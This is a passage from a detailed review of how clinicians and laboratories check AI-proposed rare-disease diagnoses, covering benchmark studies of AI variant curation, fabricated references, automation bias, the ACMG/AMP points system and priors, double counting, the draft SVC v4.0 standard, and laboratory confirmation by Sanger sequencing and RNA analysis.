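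Finally, the reviewer looks for a rival explanation, preferably in the full variant table and not just in the AI's shortlist. One good way is to set the proposed gene aside and ask which gene would come next. In 15.5% of the 200 DeepRare failures that specialists examined, the system had named a different disease with a related underlying cause. Including the cases where it named a close mimic of the true disease, 54% of the failures were wrong but close to the truth. The papers cited for such an answer will describe patients much like the real one, so reading them will tend to confirm the mistake unless the reviewer also reads about the rival.

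### Do the references hold up?

Zhao and colleagues asked ten senior rare-disease physicians to check DeepRare's references in 180 randomly chosen cases. Three physicians reviewed each case independently. They saw the patient's information, the system's diagnoses and the list of references. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis. The average accuracy was 95.4%.

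The inaccurate references were mainly web addresses that looked plausible but did not exist, or real sources about the wrong disease, which DeepRare cited because it had misdiagnosed the patient.

The paper's abstract presents the 95.4% as agreement with DeepRare's "reasoning chains", but the physicians graded references, and a diagnosis can be wrong even if all its references are accurate. Across the public test sets, DeepRare's first answer was right in 57% of cases on average. If the 180 cases were typical, about 77 had a wrong first answer. Even if every inaccurate reference belonged to one of those 77 cases, about 89% of the references in them would still have been accurate. This rough estimate assumes that each case had the same number of references.

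A reviewer who finds that a cited paper is sound and relevant has learned little about whether the diagnosis is right. A bad reference, such as an off-topic paper, is more informative and should make the reviewer doubt the diagnosis as well as the citation.

Fabricated references have also entered the published literature that reviewers use to check the AI. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University audited 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Their software looked up each reference in PubMed, Crossref and other indexes and counted it as fabricated if none listed its title. Of the 97.1 million references they could check, 4,046 were fabricated.

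About one reference in 24,000 is fabricated, but the share of papers containing at least one is rising quickly. It was about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz and colleagues think AI writing tools probably contributed, along with paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the database covers. Fabricated references are hard to spot because they fit the topic, name real researchers and have plausible dates.

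A reviewer who looks up a fabricated paper will find that it doesn't exist. Secondhand evidence is a greater risk. If a review article reports three more patients with the same variant and cites a paper for them, a busy reviewer may count the patients without opening that paper. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

### Right labels with unsound reasons

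An AI can also classify evidence correctly but give a poor reason for its classification. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested eight language models on ClinGen's records, where curators note which ACMG/AMP criteria a paper satisfies and explain why.

In one test, the models read a paper and chose the criterion it satisfied. For each correct answer, Queen and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the first model's explanation matched the curators'. The explanations matched for 49% to 70% of these correct answers, depending on the model and the prompt.

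Not all of those explanations were wrong. A paper can support a criterion in more than one way, and the method doesn't allow for valid alternatives. The judge was also imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.744 against a manual review (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o's match rate rose from 49% to 70% when the prompt included 30 worked examples, but Queen and colleagues suspect that the examples partly taught it to imitate the curators' style. Even so, they found that models often invented or misread results while getting the label right.

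A second test is more worrying for reviewers because the models accepted criteria too often, which will make a variant look better supported than it is. The models received a paper and a criterion and had to decide whether the paper satisfied it. The correct answer was yes in 43% of cases, but all eight models answered yes more often than that, and four did so about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o had the best overall score, yet it accepted 56% of the criteria that the curators had rejected.

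*VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) gave three models structured data on 100 variants and asked them to classify each variant, decide on each of five criteria and give a short reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o cited the right figures for their criteria more than 95% of the time, but Gemini, the more accurate of the two, classified only about half the variants correctly. Claude 3 Opus cited the right figures about 42% of the time and often failed to justify criteria that it had identified correctly.

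I would not rely on the accuracy figures, because the benchmark's answer key seems to be wrong. A short program generated the key and labelled 20 of the 100 variants "pathogenic". But the benchmark includes only three criteria that count towards pathogenicity (one strong, one moderate and one supporting), and under the published ACMG/AMP rules all three together reach only "likely pathogenic". When GPT-4o had the decisive evidence, it put about 80% of the supposedly pathogenic variants in that lower class, and the benchmark marked those answers wrong. The citation result is more useful because it doesn't depend on the final labels, but it is still a shallow measure, since a model can repeat the right number without having used it.

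A faulty reason matters even when the classification is right. Laboratories keep the reasons on file and share them, so a misread experiment can become evidence in a later patient's case. A reviewer who confirms only the classification would miss the error.

### Automated systems that match expert curators

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Some complete systems already perform as well as specialists. *AI-CURA, an automated LLM workflow for high-accuracy genetic variant classification*, published in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2026, reports that its fully automated system classifies variants as well as human experts do. *DeepSeek as the paradigm shift in rare disease diagnosis* describes a similar system, built on DeepSeek-R1, that matched human curators on 150 variants classified by ClinGen experts. For the criteria that require reading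 the literature, its specificity was 100%, meaning that it never accepted a criterion it should have rejected.

That is the opposite of the leniency Queen and colleagues found in their tests. The difference is probably because the DeepSeek system had a separate knowledge base for each criterion and carefully designed prompts. A hospital therefore needs to test the whole system it plans to use, and can't infer much from a benchmark of the underlying model.

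Tests on ClinGen variants also favour the AI because an expert panel has already found enough published evidence to examine these variants. The panel's conclusions are public, so they may be in a model's training data. A patient whom several teams could not diagnose is more likely to have a variant with little or no published literature.

*OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system for classifying variants linked to inherited hearing loss. It uses a language model only to extract evidence from papers, and fixed rules determine the class. All 3,185 PubMed identifiers the system cited were genuine, partly because it deletes any identifier it cannot find in PubMed.

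Its agreement with ClinGen's expert panel was lower than its perfect citations might suggest. Ye and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.57, which is moderate. Experts don't agree perfectly either. Reisle and colleagues' specialists had a kappa of 0.65 (by a related formula for more than two judges) on their own task, and laboratories sometimes classify the same variant differently.

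Reviewers should be careful about long reference lists, because the number of citations depends on the prompt as well as on the literature. Ye and colleagues had the model read the same papers on 1,930 variants twice, once with a prediction of how the variant damages the protein and once without. The model cited 7.1 times as many papers when it had the prediction. The extra evidence was useful on the whole, because it helped separate harmful variants from harmless ones.

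AI can help with the review too. Reisle and colleagues built a fact-checker that compares each CIViC entry with its source paper and flags those that don't seem to match. Editors who reviewed only the flagged entries, less than 20% of the content, would catch over half the errors. The checker would still miss a large share of them, so a clean result doesn't justify skipping the paper.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

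Automation bias can make even trained doctors less reliable reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the best recent evidence, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions were error-free, and the other's contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specified that reviewers would score the answers without knowing which group they came from.

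About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI. Patel, a physician who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. The average score was 11.6 percentage points lower with the flawed advice (73.3%) than with error-free advice (84.9%). The share of correct first-choice diagnoses was also 18.3 points lower. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the average score on the three flawed ones must have been about 23 points lower.

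The trial had no group that worked without AI. The physicians in the first group had correct advice on every case, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Some of the physicians who got a case wrong after flawed advice might also have got it wrong on their own. The trial still shows that training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect physicians from its errors.

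In a 2026 study of skin disease, non-experts tended to accept the AI's diagnosis even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the error, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

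The two studies' different tasks may explain their different results. A doctor who looks at a rash can form an opinion before reading the AI's. With a written case, the doctor may find it harder to separate their own reading from the AI's suggestion. A geneticist reviewing a proposal about an unfamiliar disease may have no prior opinion, and in that respect is closer to the non-experts.

There is little direct evidence from genetics. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes an experiment in which 31 medical geneticists diagnosed syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the AI's answer alone or the answer with a visual explanation, such as a map of the facial regions that influenced it. The experiment tested the relevant specialists, but matching a face to a syndrome is a different task from checking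 a written argument about a variant.

### Whether explanations inform or persuade

Explanations give the reviewer something to check. When LA-MARRVEL moved *VARS2* to the top of its list because of the patient's raised brain lactate, a geneticist could confirm the lactate result and look up whether *VARS2* disease causes it. A score of 27.8 alone would not allow these checks. Links to sources also save the reviewer a search, and step-by-step reasoning may help the reviewer find where an argument went wrong.

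A fluent explanation can raise a reader's confidence without improving their judgement. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. Clinicians found the written explanations more trustworthy and easier to understand, according to the summary site Deep Paper. But when the AI was wrong, they made more mistakes with the written explanations than with the maps.

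In the skin study, explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations raise their average accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 / (13 + 21)).

Proposals for old unsolved cases fall far below that level, since only a small fraction of the Boston candidates became diagnoses. A reviewer who reacted to explanations as the laypeople did would do better without them. Geneticists have more expertise than laypeople, and the physicians in the skin study did not show this pattern. But those physicians were presumably protected because they knew enough to recognise a bad answer, and a team may lack that knowledge when the AI has outperformed it.

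I think explanations are worth having on balance, provided that the reviewer checks the claims in them, for example by opening the cited paper or rechecking the lactate result. A reviewer who only reads the explanation and finds it reasonable will probably become more confident in the diagnosis than they should be.

### Blinding and second readers

The simplest form of blinding is to delay the AI's answer. The reviewer first reads the patient's features and the filtered variants, writes down a shortlist, and only then sees the AI's proposal and compares the two. This works less well on the hardest cases, where the reviewer's shortlist may be empty. An empty shortlist is not evidence against the AI's proposal.

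For those cases, a team could hide which candidate the AI chose. The reviewer would receive three genes from the patient's variant table, the AI's choice and two decoys, and pick the one that best explains the patient's condition. A language model could write an argument for each gene, all similar in length and style. If the reviewer found the decoys just as convincing, the team would know that much of the arguments' persuasiveness came from how they were written. The team should also hide the AI's confidence scores, which the Boston reviewers could see.

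A second reader helps only to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose each has a probability p of accepting a wrong proposal, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two readers each have a 20% chance of accepting a wrong proposal and their errors are unrelated, both accept it 4% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both accept it 12% of the time. Two people who read the same persuasive argument are likely to make correlated errors, and so are a junior analyst and a director who has already endorsed the case. It would be better for the second reader to start from the raw data and record a verdict before any discussion.

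Teams can also plant wrong answers to measure how often their reviewers accept them. They would take solved cases, have an AI write an argument for the wrong gene in each, and mix these proposals in with the real ones. If reviewers accepted 3 of 50 planted proposals, the estimated error rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. At Murugan's 80 minutes for each hard variant, reviewing all 50 would take one reviewer about 67 hours.

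## Combining the evidence into a classification

After expert review, a team has a list of facts about the variant. For example, almost nobody in the general population carries it, a predictor scores it as damaging, and two other patients with it have a similar disease. The team uses the ACMG/AMP framework to combine these facts and assign the variant to one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign.

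### The kinds of evidence

Each of the 28 criteria in the 2015 framework counts towards "pathogenic" or "benign" and has a default strength: supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. The main types are these:

| Type of evidence | Counts towards pathogenic | Counts towards benign |
|---|---|---|
| Population data | Variant is absent from databases of the general population, or nearly so | Variant is more common than the disease would allow |
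| Type of change | Variant stops the gene from making a protein whose loss causes the disease | Variant changes neither the protein nor the assembly of the gene's message |
| Computation | A predictor scores the variant as damaging | A predictor scores it as harmless |
| Known variants | Pathogenic variants affect the same position or region | |
| Functional tests | The protein or cell behaves abnormally | It behaves normally |
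| Families | Variant is de novo, or affected relatives share it | Affected relatives lack it |
| Patients | Variant is much more common in patients than in healthy people | Another cause already explains the disease |

The 2015 rules described in words how to combine these strengths. For example, one strong and two supporting criteria made a variant likely pathogenic. The rules gave no reason why that combination should mean 90% certainty, and no guidance for cases where some of the evidence suggested the variant was benign.

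### From words to points

In 2018, Sean Tavtigian and colleagues restated the strengths as likelihood ratios, as *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* recounts. Here the ratio compares how probable the evidence is for a pathogenic variant and for a benign one, and geneticists also call it the odds of pathogenicity. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) then converted the ratios into points that a curator can simply add up:

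odds = 350^(points / 8)

posterior = (odds × prior) / (odds × prior + 1 − prior)

The prior, usually 0.10, is the probability that the variant is pathogenic before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08.

| Strength | Points | Odds | Posterior from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 19% |
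| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |

Benign evidence counts as negative points. A variant is classified as pathogenic if its total is 10 or more, likely pathogenic if it is 6 to 9, and a VUS if it is 0 to 5.

Suppose an AI proposes a missense variant, which swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. A predictor score worth 4 points gives odds of 18.7, and absence from population databases adds 1 point, which raises the odds to 38.9. The posterior is 3.89 / (3.89 + 0.9), or 81%. "Likely pathogenic" requires 90%, so the variant is a VUS. One more independent point, perhaps from a laboratory experiment or a relative's DNA, would raise the odds to 80.9 and the posterior to 90%, just enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic.

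Tavtigian and colleagues did not measure the figure of 350 but chose it so that, with a prior of 10%, the combinations in the 2015 rules would give probabilities close to the intended 90% and 99%. The formula therefore shows that the experts' rules were mostly consistent with one another, but not that 90% of likely pathogenic variants really are pathogenic.

*acmgscaler*, which describes software for calibrating scores, identifies two combinations of criteria whose 2015 classifications do not fit their point totals. Two strong criteria made a variant pathogenic, but they add up to only 8 points, or a 97% probability that the variant is pathogenic. One very strong and one moderate criterion made it only likely pathogenic, although they add up to 10 points, or a probability of more than 99%.

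The choice of system occasionally changes a variant's class. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied the points to 6,606 variants that expert panels had classified under the written rules, and 299 of them (4.5%) changed class. Of the 3,236 variants that had been pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 71 became VUS, while only five VUS moved up to likely pathogenic. *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification* reports that some expert panels have already switched to points, including the panel for the inherited-cancer gene *TP53*.

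### Does a wider search lower the prior?

The 10% prior came from Tavtigian's experience with the *BRCA* cancer genes. Other estimates are lower. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues) estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in known disease genes are pathogenic. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) put the figure across all genes closer to 1%. The prior also varies greatly between genes. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) estimated priors for 648 genes, which ranged from almost zero to 32.2%, with a median of 5%.

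The same points lead to very different posteriors under these priors:

| Prior | 5 points | 6 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 45% | 94% |
| 4.41% | 64% | 79% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 32.2% | 95% | 97% | 99.9% |

With a prior of 1%, the 6-point variant from the example is more likely to be harmless than pathogenic. It is still classified as "likely pathogenic" because the cut-offs assume a prior of 10%.

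The prior for a variant has to describe the group from which the variant came, so it is lower when an AI system considers every gene than when a doctor recognises a classic disease and orders a test of one gene. Searching more variants does not weaken the evidence for any one of them. If a predictor score of 0.95 multiplies the odds by 19, it does so whether the laboratory looked at one variant or at 5,000.

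*CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* reports on a series of blind tests of predictors and makes a similar distinction. It uses a prior of 10% when a clinician is looking for the cause of a patient's symptoms and 1% when a laboratory is screening for unrelated findings. It also recalculates the evidence thresholds. With a prior of 1%, very strong evidence needs odds of 8,511 instead of about 350, so each point has to multiply the odds by 3.1.

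An AI reanalysis falls between these two situations. The patient is ill, which raises the chance that one of the variants matters, but the search covers far more genes than a doctor would have picked. The patient's features can justify raising the starting probability from 1% to 10%, because they rule out most genes. This multiplies the odds by 11, equivalent to about 3.3 points. A team that starts at 10% because the gene fits the patient has already used the fit as evidence and should not add more points for it later.

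A good fit is also weaker evidence when the AI can easily find one for wrong genes. Suppose a language model always writes a convincing argument for the right gene, but can also write one for a fifth of the wrong genes. A convincing argument then multiplies the odds by at most 5, which is about 2.2 points. A team could estimate the share of wrong genes that the model can argue for convincingly from the planted wrong answers it uses to test its reviewers.

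Stenton and colleagues counted the rare missense variants in 300 patients with suspected rare diseases. The median patient had about 75 in known disease genes, including one with a predictor score worth 4 points and three to five with scores worth 2 points. Across all genes, the median was one to three variants with 4 points and eight to 16 with 2. A search will therefore nearly always find a rare variant with a high score, even when something else caused the patient's disease.

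Some of these variants are pathogenic but irrelevant to the patient, like most of the strong candidates in the immune study. If 4.41% of 75 variants are pathogenic, the average patient carries about three. Laner, in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, stresses that the framework does not cover whether a variant caused a particular patient's disease. The prior probability that it did is usually lower than the prior probability that the variant is pathogenic, and has to be estimated separately.

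### How a predictor earns its points

Under the 2015 rules, predictors could count only as supporting-level evidence, and only if several agreed. The rules did not specify which tools to use or what score counted as damaging, so laboratories made different choices. Pejaver and colleagues replaced this approach with a method for working out how many points to give each score.

They began with 11,834 missense variants that laboratories had already classified in ClinVar by the end of 2019. To avoid testing a tool on its own training examples, they removed the variants that developers had used to train the tools, where they could obtain the lists. For each possible score, they then looked at the variants with similar scores and calculated a local likelihood ratio:

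likelihood ratio at score s = (density of pathogenic variants at s) / (density of benign variants at s)

Each window contained at least 100 classified variants. The threshold for 4 points was the lowest score above which the lower 95% confidence bound on the ratio always stayed high enough. Pejaver and colleagues used a prior of 4.41%, so they required odds of 33.5 for strong evidence instead of 18.7. If the predictor in the earlier example met this stricter standard, the 6-point variant's posterior would be 87% with a prior of 4.41% and 59% with a prior of 1%.

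Four of the 13 tools (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) reached 4 points for some variants. On 9,114 variants added to ClinVar a year later, their scores in that range had likelihood ratios of 39 to 57, well above the ratio required for 4 points.

Developers' recommended thresholds did much worse. CADD's usual cut-off of 20 labelled 65% of rare variants in the general population as damaging. On the calibrated scale, a score of 20 is evidence that a missense variant is benign, and a variant needs a score of at least 25.3 to get one point towards pathogenic.

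*Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to set thresholds for AlphaMissense and two other recent tools. REVEL is an older tool that combines the scores of several others.

| Points | REVEL score | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more |
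| 3 | 0.879 to 0.931 | 0.972 to 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.773 to 0.878 | 0.906 to 0.971 |
| 1 | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.792 to 0.905 |
| 0 | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.170 to 0.791 |
| Below 0 | 0.290 or less | 0.169 or less |

AlphaMissense's developers label a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores 0.564 or higher, but a score of 0.564 gets no points on the calibrated scale. Because clinical classifications use the same label, a reviewer could easily mistake it for evidence. A reviewer who sees "AlphaMissense: likely pathogenic" in an AI's argument should ask for the score. Bergquist and colleagues also found that the newer tools were at best modestly better than the four ClinGen already recommended.

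These thresholds are averages over all disease genes, and a tool can be much less reliable for a particular gene. Chen and colleagues recalibrated REVEL for *MSH2*, a gene that causes inherited bowel cancer. With the general thresholds, the tool gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of the *MSH2* variants whose class was known, compared with 93% with thresholds specific to the gene.

For REVEL, gene-specific calibration matched or beat the general thresholds in 75 of 101 genes and did worse in the rest. It also needs many classified variants, and only 132 genes, about 3% of disease genes, had enough. For 2,637 others, Chen and colleagues pooled similar stretches of protein from different genes. The thresholds are hardest to check in genes with few known variants, and those genes may explain many unsolved cases.

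### Double counting

Adding points is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the variant is pathogenic. If two pieces overlap, adding their points overstates the total evidence. Ye and colleagues explicitly state this independence assumption for their hearing-loss system, which uses the same formula.

A predictor might give a variant 4 points largely because it lies in a critical part of the protein, and a curator might then add 2 points for the same reason. The total of 6 points corresponds to a posterior of 90%, but if the curator's 2 points add no new information, the true posterior is still 68%. Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 4 points for the two criteria together. They also advise against tools that use population frequency, because the curator counts frequency separately.

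Several predictors overlap in the same way. A laboratory can also inflate the score by consulting multiple tools and reporting the highest result. ClinGen recommends choosing one tool before seeing any scores.

An AI's shortlist makes double counting easy to miss. The ranking system in *Explicable prioritization of genetic variants by integration of rule-based and machine learning* uses the probability from the ACMG/AMP formula as one of its inputs. If it ranks a variant first and a curator then finds that the variant has a high ACMG/AMP score, the score does not confirm the ranking. The same is true of any ranker that favours rare variants with high predictor scores, including Exomiser. The team should count each underlying fact once and give no points for the AI's ranking.

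Laner advises curators to find the evidence behind any classification from a database, a paper or AI software before adopting it. The 2015 rules gave a point for a report of pathogenicity from a reputable source, but Laner now treats that criterion as invalid. When an AI cites a ClinVar entry, the laboratory that submitted it may have relied on the same predictor.

### When tools learn from the labels they support

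Circularity is a deeper form of the problem. Developers train many predictors on variants that laboratories have already classified. If laboratories then use such a predictor to classify the same variants, they are partly relying on their own earlier classifications.

Pejaver and colleagues removed the training variants from the test set so that a tool could not score well by memorizing them. This does not help if predictors influenced the classifications in the test set. Stenton and colleagues state that the calibration assumes predictors played no major role in them.

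A small invented example shows how much this assumption matters. A tool gives high scores to 50 of 100 pathogenic variants and 5 of 100 benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10, worth about 3 points. If laboratories trusted the tool and wrongly classified three of the five high-scoring benign variants as pathogenic, the tool, measured against these labels, would give high scores to 53 of 103 "pathogenic" variants and 2 of 97 "benign" ones. Its likelihood ratio would rise to 25, worth more than 4 points. Laboratories would then give the tool more weight in the next round of classifications because of three wrong labels in 200.

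This risk was small when predictors could supply only 1 point, but it grows as the rules allow them more points. Calibrations that use recent ClinVar labels therefore deserve more suspicion than those that use older labels. Pejaver, Stenton and their colleagues ask laboratories to record which tool and version they used, so that later researchers can leave out classifications that depended on that tool. Calibrating against labels from experiments and family data would be better still.

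Tests on variants that experts have already classified overstate the accuracy of predictors, as they do that of AI curators. In *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance*, a model for cancer genes was right in 99.6% of its pathogenic calls on the test set. It then called 47.4% of 40,894 VUS from ClinVar pathogenic and 21.9% benign. But according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), when laboratories obtain enough new evidence to reclassify a VUS, they move it towards benign 75% to 95% of the time. The two groups of VUS differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the model's 47.4%.

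### How often laboratories agree

Laboratories often disagreed at first even when they used the same rules. In 2016, Amendola and colleagues reported a trial in which nine American laboratories applied the new ACMG/AMP rules to 99 variants. All nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. They agreed on the exact class for 34% of the variants, no better than with their own earlier methods. After they discussed the evidence and the criteria, agreement rose to 71%.

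Some disagreement comes from vague criteria and some from mistakes. Laner's examples include a variant classed as likely pathogenic on criteria that total only 2 points. In others, the criteria total only 3 to 5 points or count the same finding twice. Software can catch the arithmetic errors, but a person has to notice when two criteria rest on the same fact.

ACMG, the Association for Molecular Pathology, the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen are drafting a new version of the framework, SVC (sequence variant classification) v4.0. It keeps the five classes but uses a points system, with flow charts that curators follow for each type of evidence. It also divides VUS into low (0 to 1 point), middle (2 to 3) and high (4 to 5).

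In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested the draft standards on 30 variants. Each variant received about 26 classifications from curators at clinical laboratories and research centres. On a three-level scale (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, VUS, benign or likely benign), agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the 30. The lowest agreement was 61.5%, for a deletion that removed part of a protein. Sixteen curators called it likely pathogenic and ten called it a VUS, so a patient's report would have depended on which curator classified the variant.

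The pilot figures measure something different from the 2016 figure of 34%, which is the share of variants on which every laboratory agreed. By that measure, using all five classes, the pilot curators were unanimous on 12 of 30 variants, or 40%. This is still an improvement, because unanimity is much harder to reach among 26 people than among three.

The organisers also gave every curator the same clinical data, estimates of disease prevalence and information about how the gene causes the disease. This was sensible for testing the rules, but it meant the pilot did not measure how laboratories also differ in which papers they find and which patients they know about.

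### "Likely pathogenic" on predicted data alone

One missense variant in the pilot had only predicted data supporting pathogenicity. All 25 curators who assessed it classified it as likely pathogenic, with an expected total of 8 points. With the usual prior, 8 points corresponds to a 97% posterior probability of pathogenicity. Another variant reached the same total from functional data.

A predictor score alone cannot supply 8 points, because the published calibrations stop at 4. *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a set of developer notes for the variant classification program ELLA, describes how an early draft of SVC 4.0 handled missense variants. The curator first checks that the variant affects the relevant versions of the gene's message, then takes points from the calibration table for a predictor chosen in advance, and finally compares the variant with nearby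 ones whose class is known. Biesecker and colleagues give only the total for their test variant, but the other 4 points probably came from this last step.

"Predicted data" may therefore include some evidence from real patients. A known pathogenic variant at the same position shows that a change there can cause disease. But it is evidence about a different variant, and the predictor may have already learned from that variant.

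The draft limits double counting by sorting evidence into groups and capping the points from each. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile* gives the example of a hearing-loss variant with 9 points from observations of people and 7 from functional data. The draft also gives no points for absence from population databases, which ELLA's developers flag as a significant change. The variant in the earlier worked example would therefore fall from 5 points to 4, and its probability of being pathogenic from 81% to 68%.

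The draft is not yet in force. ClinGen launched a third pilot phase on 14 July 2026 (*v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*, 2026) and was still altering some of the caps later that month. The calculator carries a notice that it is for testing a draft and "is not intended for clinical use". The points for prediction could therefore change before laboratories adopt the standard.

There is a good case for letting prediction count for this much. Chen and colleagues report that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar are VUS, and for most variants a predictor score is often the only evidence available. Mighton and colleagues note that 78% of the more than four million variants in the database were submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most have been found in only one person. A second family with the same variant may never be found. The scores also have a measured error rate, which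 many of the older criteria lack.

High scores are also rare, which is some reassurance. Stenton and colleagues found only about one 4-point variant per patient in disease genes, and concluded that the calibrated scores were unlikely to move too many variants into the reportable classes. However, they studied a system in which a variant with 4 points was still a VUS, so their result does not cover a route to 8 points.

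Bergquist and colleagues, who include leaders of the v4.0 work, wrote in 2025 that no single source of evidence can settle a variant's role in disease, except a high population frequency. *ACMG V4 Draft Preview* (2025), the software company Zifo's account of a ClinGen workshop, reports that under the draft one evidence code can be enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic, where the old rules required at least two. It criticises the draft for relying heavily on predictive and functional data and placing less emphasis on observations of people.

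The unanimous result in the pilot does not resolve this objection. The 25 curators followed the same flow chart with the same data, so their agreement shows that the instructions were clear, not that 25 people independently concluded that the variant causes disease. When Biesecker and colleagues asked whether the curators agreed with the class they had reached, 8% said no. Disagreement was much higher, at 42%, for two variants that reached likely benign on a single negative point.

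The objection is stronger when an AI proposed the variant. A ranker may have selected the variant for its predictor score, and a language model may have based its argument on the same score. If the team then classifies the variant on predicted data, nobody in the process has tested it in a cell, a relative or a second patient. The team still reviews the patient's features, but the AI chose the gene to fit them.

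Researchers could settle the dispute by collecting 400 variants with 8 points from prediction and obtaining functional or family evidence that does not depend on the predictor. If 8 points really mean a 97% chance that a variant is pathogenic, about ten of the 400 should turn out not to be. If 40 did, the points would overstate the strength of the evidence. Until someone has done this, a team with an AI-proposed variant supported only by predictions would be wise to seek at least one piece of non-computational evidence before telling the family.

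## Testing the variant in the laboratory

When an AI has picked out a variant largely because of its predicted effects, an accredited laboratory first has to confirm that the patient carries the variant. If the evidence is still too weak to settle its classification, a diagnostic or research laboratory can run a functional test to measure the variant's actual effects.

### Confirming that the variant exists

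Laboratories usually confirm a small variant by Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads one short stretch of DNA at a time. The laboratory copies the stretch around the variant and reads it as a trace of coloured peaks. Two peaks overlap where the patient's two gene copies differ. The method is unlikely to repeat an error from exome or genome sequencing because it doesn't need software to piece together millions of fragments. *A novel splicing variant in NBAS identified by minigene assay* (2025) used Sanger sequencing to check an exome finding in a patient with an infantile liver disease and in the patient's parents and siblings.

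The confirmation method has to suit the variant. A Sanger trace can look normal despite a large deletion because the other chromosome still supplies the sequence. According to OpenAI, the team used follow-up genome sequencing to check the 22q11.2 deletion that the Boston model had inferred. If a gene has a pseudogene, the laboratory must copy only the real gene, or it may mistake a variant in the pseudogene for one in the gene itself.

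Confirming that the variant is present guards against sequencing errors and, if the laboratory uses a fresh sample, against swapped tubes. It provides no evidence that the variant is harmful.

### Reading the RNA

A gene's coding sequence comes in pieces, called exons, with non-coding introns between them. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, then splices the RNA by cutting out the introns and joining the exons. A variant that disrupts splicing can make the cell skip an exon or keep part of an intron, and the resulting protein is often cut short.

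*Routine RNA-based analysis of potential splicing variants facilitates genomic diagnostics* (Drost, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) describes 202 suspected splicing variants that a Rotterdam laboratory tested between 2015 and 2023. For most of them, staff extracted RNA from the patient's blood or cultured skin cells. They converted the RNA back into DNA, copied the region around the variant and separated the copies by size. A skipped exon produces a shorter copy, and Sanger sequencing then shows exactly what is missing.

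Of the 202 variants, 128 (63%) disrupted splicing. Software had already flagged most of the variants before testing, so this rate does not apply to variants in general. After weighing the RNA results with the other evidence, the laboratory reclassified 85 of the 177 VUS as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 11 as benign or likely benign. Results took between two weeks and four months.

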